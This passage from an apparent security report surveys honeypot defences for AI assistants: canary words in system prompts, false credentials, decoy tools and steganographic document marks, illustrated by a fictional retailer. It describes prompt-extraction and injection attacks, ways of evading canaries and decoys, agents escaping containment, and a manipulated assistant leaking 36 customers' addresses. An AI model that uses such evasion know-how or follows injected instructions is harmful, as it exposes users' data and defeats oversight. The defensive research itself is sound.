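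Language models made it possible to hide a decoy in a system prompt. *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) presented a free program that puts a random "canary word" in front of an assistant's system prompt. The word should never appear in a reply. If it does, somebody has probably got the assistant to recite its instructions, and Rebuff stores that person's message to help it recognise similar ones later. The project closed in 2025, but others still use the technique.

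### Where to put a decoy and where to watch it

Companies can plant five main kinds of decoy around an assistant. Some of the alarms depend on tool arguments, which are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as an order number or email address.

| Decoy | What raises the alarm | Where the monitor looks | Misuse it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked string in the system prompt | The string appears in a reply | Output text | Someone is extracting the assistant's instructions |
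| False credential in the model's text | The credential leaves the assistant, or someone tries to log in with it | Output text, tool arguments, network requests, login attempts | Theft of passwords and keys |
| False customer record | The lookup tool fetches the record | Tool arguments and results | Lookups for impostors, bulk copying |
| False internal document | The search returns the document, or an answer quotes it | Retrieval log, output text | Snooping, wrong permissions, hidden instructions that collect files |
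| Decoy tool | The model calls the tool | Tool calls | An attacker is directing the assistant |

A marked string, or canary, is the simplest of these to add, but it is useless if the model leaves it out when reciting its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested Rebuff and a similar program called Vigil with 11,000 messages written to extract a system prompt from GPT-3.5. With default settings, neither program's canary check caught any of the leaks. The model recited its instructions without the canary, apparently because it didn't treat the random string in front as part of the instructions.

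Moving the string into the middle of the instructions made little difference. It helped to add a sentence telling the model that the string was a secret, to be included only if somebody asked for its instructions. The exception matters because a canary only works if it leaks along with the text around it. An attacker can still avoid the check by asking for the instructions in reverse word order or in a simple code, because the monitor looks for the exact string.

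A false credential is useful where the model's text might otherwise contain a real one. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, describe a design that keeps real keys in the software that runs the tools and puts only false ones where the model can read them. To see why this matters, suppose the text contains *m* real keys and *k* false ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart steals one at random. The chance that it is false is

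k / (m + k).

If the text contains one real key and four decoys, a leak of one key at random has an 80% chance of exposing a decoy. With no real keys in the text, the chance is 100%, and a leak goes undetected only if the monitor fails to recognise the decoy. But if the text labels the one real key as the key to the order database, an attacker can ask for it directly, and the four decoys barely improve the chance of detection.

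Chauhan and Revankar's monitor scans the assistant's replies but not its tool arguments, so it would miss a key that the assistant puts in an outgoing email. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) checks the arguments of every tool call before the tool runs. It uses five planted false credentials, including an administrator's password and a database's connection details. In the standard tests, these never raised an alarm because the assistants never opened the files that contained them. The false credentials did catch attacks that specifically tried to steal credentials.

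A monitor on the login page gives Pellworth another chance to detect a leak. An attacker might get the false password past the text monitor by having the assistant spell it backwards, but has to restore the original spelling to log in. The login monitor then detects the password, however the assistant disguised it. But this alarm comes only after the leak, and only if the attacker tries the password.

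False documents are harder to place because an internal assistant's search retrieves documents by meaning. If Pellworth plants a document called "Directors' bonuses 2026", the search may return it when the HR manager asks a legitimate question about pay, and trigger a false alarm. Rassul and Rashid consider false credentials safe from false alarms only where a legitimate assistant has no reason to read, and the same is true of false documents.

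One solution is to put the false document in a folder that no employee has permission to open. If the search ever returns it, the software has used the wrong permissions, as the business platform Tallam described did when it fell back on a general login. This decoy would not catch a curious employee whose permissions work properly. To catch one, Pellworth needs a document that staff can open but that nobody's job requires, much like the Kennedy record.

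### Tools that no task needs

A decoy tool appears in the list of tools that the model reads before it answers. The model can call it like any other tool, but the call only raises an alarm. InfoQ (2026) describes such "honeypot actions" as one layer of the defences that Niv Rabin's team developed at the security company CyberArk. Rabin had earlier proposed them to catch direct manipulation, and Rassul and Rashid extended the idea to hidden instructions.

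The three decoys have deliberately obvious names: `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` and `system_admin_console`. If Pellworth named a decoy `customer_report`, the assistant would call it whenever a manager asked for a report on customers. No honest request requires a tool that sends data to an attacker's server. `export_all_user_data` is less clear-cut, since a company moving to new software may well want to export everything.

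Decoy tools can catch attackers who start by asking an assistant for the names of its tools, as Zenity did when it attacked its replica of McKinsey's assistant. An attacker who sees the list may try a decoy that appears to export every customer's record. The decoy won't detect an attacker who instead asks for the real email tool by name.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adds a detector for decoy tools to prompt-shield, a free program for protecting assistants. The detector comes with five default decoy names, such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. It is triggered by a call to a decoy tool, which it treats as certain proof of an attack, or by a decoy's name in text that the assistant receives, which it scores at 0.95 out of 1.

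The second trigger can raise an alarm before the model acts, but it is also more likely to be wrong. For example, an employee might ask Pellworth's internal assistant about a security bulletin that mentions `admin_shell`, and the detector would react to the name. An attacker can also tell the assistant to avoid the default names, which are public, so Pellworth should use the option to choose its own.

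Munirathinam claims "one hundred percent precision" for calls to decoy tools, meaning that every such alarm is a real attack. This figure was not measured. It rests on the assumption that no honest request leads to the tool, but models sometimes call the wrong tool by mistake. The detector has passed 20 unit tests, which check that the code recognises a decoy call in the formats that assistants use. Tests on working assistants would be needed to show how often a manipulated assistant would make such a call.

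### One false order at Pellworth

In March, a security analyst at Pellworth creates a fictional customer called Judith Farrow, whose record shows that she ordered a £54 casserole dish and cancelled the order the same day. Because the order was cancelled, the warehouse has nothing to send and Pellworth's sales figures don't change, but the record contains a name, an address, an email address and a telephone number. Pellworth controls the mailbox and the telephone line, so it will know if anyone emails or calls her.

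The order's number, 4471906, is in sequence with the genuine orders around it. Pellworth's order numbers end in a check digit, calculated from the other digits so that changing any one digit makes the number invalid. A customer who mistypes one digit therefore can't open Judith's order by accident.

The analyst adds the decoy number to a list on a separate system that the assistant can't read, as Juels and Rivest did with the positions of the real passwords. Nothing in the record marks it as false, because the model reads the whole record whenever it looks up an order, and a field labelled "decoy" could end up in a reply to the attacker.

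A man opens the chat window without signing in. He says he works for the courier firm, that rain has ruined the labels on a van full of parcels, and that he needs the names and addresses for some order numbers. The system prompt requires the model to ask for each customer's postcode, but the model gives him 36 addresses without doing so. He then enters order number 4471906.

The model produces an order-lookup call like the previous 36. Pellworth's software runs it, finds the number on the list of decoys and holds the result before the model can use it. The analyst on duty receives this entry:

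| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 13 October, 19:42:08 |
| Alarm | Lookup of decoy order 4471906 |
| Account | Customer-service assistant |
| Source | Website chat, user not signed in |
| Conversation | C-80213, open for 14 minutes |
| Earlier lookups in conversation | 36 orders, 36 customers |
| Postcodes supplied | 0 |
| Reply | Held |

The alarm is useful because the analyst can use the conversation number to find the man's messages and the other lookups. Pellworth learns from Judith's record that something is wrong, but the people harmed are the 36 customers whose addresses the man already has.

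The entry doesn't identify the man or prove what he intended. Spitzner similarly warned in 2003 that a honeytoken alarm may only indicate unauthorised behaviour, and that the company needs other evidence to confirm malice. Here the 36 earlier lookups provide that evidence. If the man had asked only for Judith's order, the analyst would first have had to rule out a test by a colleague or a software fault.

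### Realistic decoys without real people's data

Judith is fictional, but her record has to look like a real Pellworth customer's. The easiest way to make a realistic record is to copy a genuine one and change the name, but an impostor who obtained the copy would then have a real person's address or telephone number. A fully invented record, on the other hand, can look fake. A careful attacker will avoid a record if the postcode doesn't match the town, or if the telephone number is from the range that broadcasters use for fictional characters.

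Researchers have tried to learn the patterns in real data without copying it. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, HoneyGen, which extracts rules from a company's database and creates artificial records that follow them. For Pellworth, such a rule might be that a postcode belongs to its town, or that nobody receives a refund before paying. In tests, people could not distinguish HoneyGen's records from genuine ones.

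Chauhan and Revankar use a similar approach for credentials. For each type of key, their program counts how often one character follows another in real keys, adds random noise to the counts, and uses them to generate false keys with similar patterns. The noise limits how much any single real key can influence the result. This is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a result would be almost as likely without any one person's data, or in this case without any one key. The guarantee protects the real keys but doesn't ensure that the false ones look convincing, so Chauhan and Revankar test that separately.

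Language models can produce many more kinds of decoy. Reti and colleagues used them to generate seven, including invoices, databases, log files and passwords. They combined 16 building blocks into 210 prompts and found that the best prompt for one model did not necessarily work well on another. When GPT-3.5 generated the decoy passwords, an attacking program could pick out the real one 15.15% of the time, compared with 29.29% for Juels and Rivest's methods. That result is encouraging, but Reti and colleagues measured quality only for passwords and one type of website file, so their results don't show that a generated customer record would fool somebody who knows Pellworth's business.

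*PHANTOM* (2026) criticises earlier honeytokens for being static and proposes ones that fit the organisation. A false supplier contract at Pellworth, for example, should mention cast-iron pans and use the company's usual contract numbers. Pellworth could generate one by showing a language model genuine contracts, but sending those to an outside AI service would expose confidential data, so it should run the model on its own computers or write the examples by hand. It should also check each generated name and address against its customer database, because a model can produce details that match a real person.

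### Keeping decoys out of honest work

A realistic decoy can also mislead the company that planted it. If a manager asks the internal assistant how many casserole dishes customers cancelled in March, the answer will be one too high because it includes Judith's fake order. A fake supplier contract is worse, because a buyer might base a real negotiation on its prices.

Pellworth could keep decoys out of its reports by having a separate program remove them from a copy of the database, then producing the reports from that copy. If the filter were in the reports themselves, anyone who could read it could also read the list of decoys. For documents, the search software can check each result against the list and remove any decoy before the model reads it, while still raising the alarm. The employee then gets an answer based only on genuine documents.

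Other software may open the false record for legitimate reasons. A backup program copies every order, and the marketing department may email everyone who has bought cookware. If each of these sets off an alarm, the analyst will soon ignore all alarms. Pellworth can exclude the backup program's account from the alarm if it monitors that account in some other way. It can also record that Judith doesn't want marketing emails. The alarm must still cover the assistant's own account, because an impostor would use it.

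Decoys also go out of date. By 2028, a decoy customer whose only order was in 2026 will look less interesting to an attacker, and Pellworth may have deleted the genuine orders around hers. If Pellworth changes its password format, the old decoy passwords will stand out. Pellworth should replace a decoy after it triggers an alarm, because the attacker may recognise it and warn others. It should also replace decoys when an employee who knew the list leaves.

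Software can renew some decoys automatically. Juels and Rivest's system generates a new set of false passwords whenever a user changes the real one, and Vigil creates a new canary for each conversation. If Pellworth has kept a record of its canaries and someone later publishes its system prompt with the canary still in it, Pellworth can find the conversation the text came from.

### Documents that carry a hidden mark

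These monitors cover only Pellworth's own systems, so they don't help when an employee pastes a document into an outside chatbot, or when a thief uses a language model to search stolen files for anything valuable. Some decoy files contact a server when someone opens them, but no signal arrives if the computer is offline or the AI service keeps only the text.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a mark in the text itself. Steganography means concealing one message inside another. A program calculates a number for each file from a secret key and writes it into the document in three ways: it replaces ordinary spaces with special ones that look the same, inserts characters that have no width, and swaps some Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Readers can't see these changes,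 but software designed to detect them can recover the number.

A small language model can also write new decoy documents whose word choices encode the number. This takes a second or more per document, while marking an existing document takes less than a millisecond.

| What happens to the text | Existing document, three marks | Generated document, marked wording and characters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reformatting | Mark survives | Mark survives |
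| Routine clean-up by an AI service | Mark survives | Mark survives |
| Deliberate removal of unusual characters | Mark lost | Mark survives in 97% of cases |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Mark lost | Mark lost |

The tests used whole documents, but employees often paste only a paragraph. In the letter-swapping method, each suitable letter carries one binary digit of a 144-digit message, and 35–40% of the characters in English text are suitable. The mark therefore takes up roughly the first 400 characters of the document, so a paragraph copied from page three doesn't contain it. Raz and colleagues suggest repeating the mark throughout the document, which might help.

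Somebody also has to look for the mark. Raz and colleagues assume that either the AI service does this or the company runs a proxy that its employees' requests pass through. Pellworth can set up its own proxy, which would catch an employee who uploads a marked contract from the office but not one who does so on a home computer. No AI service would receive a document that a thief gives to a model running on their own machine.

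Raz and colleagues put marked files among 288 files on a test computer. The marked files looked sensitive, and some had names that suggested passwords or cryptocurrency, which made them likely targets. The researchers then released ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. This ransomware used a language model to choose which files to attack. In both protected runs, the proxy detected a marked file and cut off the model before the ransomware had locked anything.

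A marked supplier contract isn't strictly a honeypot, because Pellworth's buyers need to read it. But nobody needs to send it to an outside AI service, so the mark works like a honeypot for that use only. If Pellworth approves an outside service for summarising contracts, the alarm will no longer be a clear sign of misuse.

### Honeypots for other people's AI agents

Many recent honeypots for AI are meant instead to catch outside agents that break into computer networks. The agent belongs to the attacker, and the decoys are servers, files and credentials that it may find while breaking in. Rassul and Rashid distinguish their traps, which sit inside an assistant's list of tools, from those in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which protect a network from hostile agents.

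Pellworth can read its own assistant's whole conversation and stop any tool call, but an attacker's agent is visible only through the requests it sends. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore built decoy services that make an agent reveal something about itself. One gives out false credentials only after the agent writes an explanation. The researchers used such text, together with what the agents said about themselves, to identify the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

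The defender also has more freedom to deceive an outside agent. The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) sends all further requests from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the website, where the agent can do no harm. If Pellworth did this to its own assistant, genuine customers might get false answers. Evidence for these traps is still limited. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies have compared systems that use them with equally well-protected systems that have no decoys.

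Some products and designs combine the two purposes. SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Acalvio puts false credentials and decoy tools in files that a company's own agents read, and surrounds those agents with decoy servers and decoy agents. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a false entry in the file that lists an assistant's tool servers. The entry is meant to catch an intruder who has broken into an employee's computer and reads the file to find other systems to attack. The intruder may be a person or an AI agent, and need not have manipulated the assistant.

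A company that uses both kinds of trap has to keep them apart. Some traps for outside agents contain hidden instructions meant to make an attacker's agent reveal itself or abandon the attack. If Pellworth left such a file in a folder that its internal assistant searches, the assistant could retrieve it while answering an employee's ordinary question and might follow the instructions.

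## What do honeypots catch, and what do they miss?

A honeypot fails when an attacker gets what they want without touching it, or when someone with an honest reason touches it and sets off a false alarm. Researchers have tested both kinds of failure, but the tests are recent and mostly small. Simple arithmetic can supplement them, because the chance that an attacker opens a decoy depends largely on how many decoys there are and how many records the attacker opens.

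### AgentShield's three layers

AgentShield, which Rassul and Rashid published in May 2026, protects an assistant with three layers. Two are decoys: the tools with obviously malicious names and the false credentials. The third is an allowlist, a list of permitted values for the arguments of real tools. At Pellworth, an allowlist might permit refunds only to the card that paid for the order. An attempt by the assistant to refund any other card would raise an alarm.

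Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and mixtures of languages, and planted them in tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. They tested four models from three providers, two of them commercial models (GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini).

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Alarms as a share of all attack attempts | 25.8–36.5% |
| Alarms among attacks counted as successful, GPT-4o mini | 117 of 129 (90.7%) |
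| Alarms among attacks counted as successful, GPT-5-mini | 125 of 125 (100%) |
| False alarms in ordinary use, GPT-4o mini | 0 of 485 |

The first row looks worse than the next two because the models ignored most of the attacks, and AgentShield has nothing to detect when an assistant ignores an attack. For a company, the important figure is how many of the remaining attacks raise an alarm, and that figure looks excellent.

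These results are weaker evidence for decoys than they seem, because the allowlist produced most of the alarms and the false credentials produced none. The allowlist isn't a decoy, since it monitors real tools that honest tasks also use. It can raise a false alarm whenever the list is incomplete, for example when Pellworth pays a new supplier for the first time. Rassul and Rashid also acknowledge that none of the three layers raises an alarm if an attacker has the assistant use an approved tool to send data to a contact already on the list.

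Rassul and Rashid count 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini but also report an attack success rate of 0% for the same model. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. The attack success rate probably follows AgentDojo's rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the assistant carries out the attacker's instruction. The 125 probably include attempts in which the assistant started to obey, perhaps by calling a decoy tool, but achieved nothing for the attacker. The overall figures support this reading, because no model's attack success rate was above 10%, yet at least a quarter of all attempts raised an alarm. Many of the alarms must therefore have come from attacks that the success rate excludes.

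If an attack counts as successful because the assistant made a call that AgentShield monitors, a detection rate of 100% is almost guaranteed. The result for GPT-5-mini may therefore show only that the alarms work when something triggers them. The result for GPT-4o mini is more informative because AgentShield missed 12 attacks on that model, which means the definition of success cannot have depended entirely on the alarms.

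AgentShield does have one clear advantage over programs that look for malicious text. The attacker's language makes no difference to it, because a call to a decoy tool looks the same in any language. Rassul and Rashid tried two text-scanning programs on the same kinds of prompts. One classified 97.5% of harmless Kurdish messages as attacks, and the other missed about 99% of the attacks in every language.

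A further 1,728 runs used attacks adapted to AgentShield, based on three levels of knowledge about how it worked. None evaded it on the commercial models. However, Rassul and Rashid wrote all the attacks themselves, and a determined outsider might do better. They also tried a second benchmark, but fewer than 1% of its attacks succeeded against current models, which left almost nothing to detect.

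### What no false alarms in 485 runs means

False alarms could still happen even though none occurred in 485 runs. Rassul and Rashid calculate a 95% confidence interval of zero to 0.79% for the false alarm rate. A detector with a true rate of 0.79% would produce no false alarms in 485 runs about 2% of the time, so the test can't quite rule that rate out.

Suppose Pellworth's assistants handle 50,000 comparable conversations a month. At the upper end of the interval, the number of false alarms would be

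0.0079 × 50,000 = 395 a month,

or about 13 a day. The true number could be far lower, and even zero, but the test can't tell Pellworth which.

Because real attacks are rare, the analyst's workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. For example, if ten of the 50,000 conversations are attacks and eight of those raise an alarm, only eight of the alarms the analyst reviews are real.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
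|---|---|---|
| 0.79% | 395 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 14% |
| 0.002% | 1 | 89% |

An analyst who finds one real attack among every 50 alarms will soon stop looking carefully. If there is only one false alarm a month, every alarm should be investigated immediately. But Pellworth would need about 192,000 runs without a false alarm to show by testing alone that the false alarm rate is below 0.002%.

The case for decoys therefore rests on their having no honest use, rather than on the 485 runs. If nobody has an honest reason to open Judith Farrow's order, it will stay unopened however many honest conversations there are. Munirathinam's figure of 100% precision for decoy tools rests on the same argument. Pellworth can check the argument for each decoy by listing every person and program that might touch it. It can't do the same for an allowlist or a filter, because those have to classify honest activity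 all day.

### Decoys in everyday use

The argument depends on how complete the list is, and people and programs have touched decoys for reasons nobody expected. *From Lure to Alert* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes two trials of decoy emails in Microsoft 365. O'Donnell, a security engineer at Microsoft, hid the emails in folders that a mailbox's owner wouldn't see but a search would still reach. Each email contained words that thieves tend to search for, such as "password" or "payroll". An alarm went off when the audit log showed that something had opened the email.

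In the first trial, 50 decoy emails produced three alarms in three months. Two were false, but one false alarm every six weeks is manageable. The third was a real incident, which surprised O'Donnell because it involved an insider. The alarm came two days after the company began processing someone's departure, and investigators started work within an hour. The log recorded 17,281 emails opened in the busiest week, so this was large-scale copying.

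The second trial went worse for the defenders. They had switched off the decoys for "invoice" and "wire" and kept those for eight other terms. An intruder then made just two searches, for "invoice" and "wire". O'Donnell calls this kind of tuning a bet that the defender sometimes loses. Everyday business words make poor decoys because honest users search for them, but a thief who wants to redirect a payment searches for them too.

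Decoy credentials have also worked in a real attack. On 26 April 2025, an intruder exploited a flaw in an automated process at the software company Grafana Labs and stole credentials from its code repositories, including a false key for Amazon's cloud service. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the intruder ran a program to check which of the stolen keys worked, and the check set off an alarm. The alarm came after the theft, but staff contained the intrusion within minutes, and the company found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data.

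A handful of Grafana Labs employees set off decoys by looking around before the company told staff about them. Announcing decoys reduces such accidents but may warn a dishonest employee. For Pellworth, a sensible compromise might be to tell all staff that decoys exist but tell only a few people where they are.

Decoys can reveal leaks outside the company's own systems. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each with its own fake secrets. Attackers later used some of these secrets, and Dragos traced them to three providers. Dragos had sent some of these prompts with a setting instructing the provider not to keep the data. A customer could hardly have discovered the leaks any other way, because they happened on somebody else's computers.

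These decoys all protected mailboxes, code repositories or prompts, not an assistant that a stranger was manipulating. They caught real thieves, but their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many thieves never touched a decoy.

### The chance that a thief takes a decoy

In June 2026, Chauhan and Revankar published a formula for the chance of detecting the theft of one credential, taken at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys. It also allows for the monitor's miss rate β, the probability that the monitor fails to recognise a leaked decoy. The chance of detection is

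P = (k / (m + k)) × (1 − β).

With five decoys, three real credentials and a miss rate of 10%, the result is

5/8 × 0.9 = 0.5625,

or about 56%. Raising the number of decoys to 20 would bring it to 78%. Removing the three real credentials from the text would bring it to 90%, and there would be nothing left to steal.

Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, not a security theorem, because the chance of detection falls towards zero if a label shows which credential is real.

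In their tests, detection depended heavily on whether the attack leaked a decoy. When a false credential did leak, their monitor recognised it 99% of the time. But a monitor that looked only for leaked decoys detected 30% of a mixture of published attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Adding a filter for suspicious incoming text raised detection to 82%, but the combination also flagged 15% of the harmless prompts, which would mean 7,500 false alarms a month at Pellworth's volume.

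Decoys did worse when secrets leaked slowly. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial 20-turn conversations in which an attacker extracted a secret gradually, over four to eight of the turns. Decoys alone detected three of the 50 attacks (6%). A monitor that estimated how much had leaked over the whole conversation detected 90%, on average by the ninth turn. It tended to miss attackers who took what they wanted early and left.

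Chauhan and Revankar describe the results as preliminary. Fifty conversations are too few for a precise figure, and three in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 16%. The explanation is convincing, though. The decoy monitor checks each reply separately, and no single reply contains enough of the decoy for the monitor to recognise it.

### Bulk theft and single lookups

Customer records differ from credentials because a company has far more of them. Suppose Pellworth adds 20 decoys to 10,000 real orders. An impostor who opens one order at random has a chance of

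20 / 10,020 ≈ 0.2%

of opening a decoy. For a thief who opens many different orders, it is easier to calculate the chance of avoiding every decoy. A thief who opens 500 of the 10,020 orders leaves 95% of them unopened, so each decoy has about a 95% chance of being among those. The chance that all 20 are is about 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The thief therefore meets at least one decoy about 64% of the time.

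| Orders opened at random | Chance of opening at least one decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 37 | 7% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 64% |
| 1,500 | 96% |

The man who claimed to work for the courier firm opened 37 orders, including Judith's. Pellworth's decoys were so sparse that it would usually have missed him.

The table also doesn't show how much the thief has read when the alarm goes off. If the thief opens orders in random order, the average number of real ones opened before the first decoy is *m* / (*k* + 1). With 20 decoys among 10,000 orders, that is about 476. Pellworth would need 199 decoys to bring the average down to 50. So even a successful alarm may come after the thief has read hundreds of customers' orders, although it can protect the other 9,500 or so.

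Placement can improve these odds if the thief tries order numbers in sequence. If Pellworth spaces its 20 decoys evenly, every run of 501 consecutive orders contains one, and the chance of hitting a decoy in a run of 500 rises from 64% to nearly 100%. But even spacing doesn't help with short runs, such as 37 consecutive orders, where the chance is still only about 7%.

More decoys barely help against an attacker who wants one particular person. A man looking for his former partner's address will ask only for her order, so he would have no reason to open a decoy even if Pellworth had as many decoys as customers. The attackers who took over Instagram accounts likewise chose accounts they already wanted. Decoys are therefore much better at detecting bulk theft than targeted lookups, though a targeted lookup may do more harm to the person concerned.

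### Marks in every passage

One way to avoid this problem is to mark the genuine documents. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, a system that adds meaningless strings to every passage an assistant retrieves. A normal answer doesn't need these strings, so if one appears, the model is probably copying the passage word for word, and the software stops the answer before the user sees that part.

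The tests used three assistants, each with 500 passages, and attacks that tried up to 1,500 times to copy the whole collection. Without protection, the attacks recovered between 50% and 97% of the passages. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 9%, even though the software didn't block users after detecting an attack, so a company that blocked them would lose fewer passages.

CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attempts. The marks alone would have detected 98.2%, but their detection rate fell when attackers knew about them and tried to keep them out of the answer, to 52% with one approach and 23% with another. CanaryRAG therefore also sends each question to a second copy of the model, with an added instruction to repeat the marks. If the second copy doesn't repeat them, something in the user's message is probably suppressing them. This restored detection to 94–96% but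 nearly doubled the computation.

The false alarm rate was between 0.08% and 0.15%, or 40 to 75 interrupted answers a month at 50,000 conversations. A mark in a genuine document causes more false alarms than a decoy that nobody needs, because some users have an honest reason to ask for a passage word for word.

Xie and colleagues designed the system to prevent large-scale copying and don't claim it protects individual facts. If the rival retailer's hidden instruction extracts only the price of a cast-iron pan, the answer contains none of the marks. Marks cover every document, which decoys can't, but like decoys, they are weak against someone who wants only one fact.

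### Detection without prevention

Decoys can easily get credit for stopping an attack that another measure stopped. *Optional Traps*, a November 2026 study, separates the two effects. It tested AI agents that attack a computer system from outside, not a company's own assistant, but the question of which measure stopped the attack applies to both.

The target was an imitation service that held artificial records. One of its pages revealed a working key, which anyone could use to export the records. In an exploratory trial, decoys were placed alongside this real weakness. In both sessions with decoys, the attacking agent ignored them all, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. An attacker who already has a way in does not need to use a decoy.

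The main study moved the decoy to where the real key had been. It compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each.

| Version of the service | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page reveals a false key, and using it raises an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

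Removing the weakness accounted for all the measurable prevention, but the decoy let the service identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but tried a credential that the service didn't recognise, and it neither exported the records nor set off the alarm.

Pellworth could remove the weakness by programming the order lookup to refuse any order that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer. The man with the van full of parcels would then get no addresses, with or without decoys. Pellworth would learn from Judith's record that he had tried, but it might learn the same from a log of refused lookups. The study doesn't test such a log, since the version with the page removed had no alarm of any kind. It is therefore still unknown how much a decoy adds to a well-monitored refusal.

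Decoys can also catch legitimate clients. In a later trial in the study, which involved several agents, a legitimate client had the correct key in its instructions but used a false key it found on the page instead, and lost its access. A human employee would probably have used the key they already had. As companies give more work to AI agents, decoys that look useful will catch some legitimate ones, so an automatic response should be easy to reverse. In this study, the service cut clients off for 15 minutes.

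These results come from one imitation service and two small models that run on a personal computer. Even 0 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. The finding about prevention is still hard to dismiss because it follows from the design of the service: an agent can't steal records with a key that doesn't exist.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* reports similar results for the system that moves confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of a website. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real site in 26 of 40 tasks without the system and in five with it. The system confirmed attackers when they touched a decoy or sent attack code to a page it had predicted they would target. The protection came from moving them away from the real site, and the study didn't test whether blocking them would have worked as well. It also cites a system that placed decoys beside a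 weakness that remained open, where the attackers' success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, reports a more favourable result for detection. In 951 simulated attacks on a cloud network, 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator rights touched a decoy before their first critical action. Agents that get that far have usually explored a lot, so they have had more chances to encounter a decoy than an agent that goes straight to a leaked key. But an alarm stops an attack only if a person or a program acts on it in time. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), the baseline network already contained ordinary decoys, and the agents still achieved at least one of their aims in 70 of 71 runs.

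### Attackers who expect decoys

Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites research in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect are honeypots. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive, and expects published research on decoys to end up in future models' training data. Decoys may therefore work less well in 2028 than results from 2026 suggest.

A thief who can recognise decoys is less likely to be caught. If the thief recognises and avoids half of Pellworth's 20 decoys, the chance of detection in a random draw of 500 orders falls from 64% to 40%. However, the thief has to recognise a decoy before opening it, because opening it raises the alarm. That is difficult with an order, which is only a number until the assistant looks it up. It is easier with a document whose title reveals that it is a decoy, or with a decoy tool whose name and description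 are visible to anyone who persuades the assistant to list its tools.

An attacker's suspicion of decoys can also help the defender. In Tracebit's simulated attacks, agents took over the whole network in 20% of runs, but in only 3% when told there might be decoys. The warned agents apparently became too cautious to use real opportunities. But a human thief who already knows which customer to ask for has less reason to hesitate.

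### Which leaks would raise an alarm

A decoy responds to what the assistant does, whatever the reason, so it can work even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) presents honeytokens as a way to detect and stop agents that exceed their task or escape from a restricted environment. It combines them with inference hooks, which let another program intervene while the model is running.

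But many of the leaks that assistants cause involve only genuine records and permitted tools, so decoys don't detect them. For example, a manager can work out a colleague's salary from two genuine files without opening a decoy. The answers in the table are for a company that has realistic decoys and alarms that cover the assistant's own account.

| Leak or misuse | Would a decoy raise an alarm? | Reason |
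|---|---|---|
| An impostor gets one customer's details or takes over one account | Almost never | The attacker asks for a real person |
| A customer forges an approval for a refund | No | The order and the refund tool are genuine |
| A stranger copies customer records in bulk | Probably | The chance rises with every record opened |
| Hidden instructions ask for one fact, such as the price of a pan | Rarely | The search returns genuine documents on the subject |
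| Hidden instructions collect everything the assistant can reach | Probably | A wide search is likely to include a decoy |
| Someone extracts the system prompt | Sometimes | The canary has to leak in a form the monitor recognises |
| Someone steals credentials from the model's text | Probably, if the text contains no real ones | Otherwise the attacker may take a real one |
| Someone extracts a secret in small pieces | Rarely | No single reply contains enough of a decoy |
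| An assistant sends a customer a phishing message | No | The attack needs only genuine data and the assistant's reply |
| An employee's ordinary question brings up an overshared file | No | The file is genuine and the employee has permission to open it |
| The search runs with the wrong permissions | Sometimes | A question has to match a decoy in a closed folder |
| Permitted files reveal a secret in combination | No | The employee may open every file involved |
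| An employee looks through confidential files out of curiosity | Sometimes | A decoy has to be among the files that interest them |
| A departing employee copies files needed for the job | Sometimes | Copying everything may include a decoy, but a careful selection won't |
| A shared chat thread shows one person's data to others | No | The assistant retrieves genuine data for someone entitled to it |
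| An assistant publishes confidential documents | Only if they carry a mark | A monitor has to check the text before publication |
| An employee pastes a document into an outside chatbot | Only if it carries a mark | The text has to pass through a connection that the company monitors |

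## Which controls stop a manipulated assistant from doing harm?

Honeypots are a second line of defence, because they miss the many leaks that involve only genuine records and permitted tools. To prevent those leaks, a company has to limit what the assistant can do. The most reliable limits don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, even if an attacker persuades the model to approve a large refund, a program can block any refund above a fixed limit.

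### Checks in ordinary code

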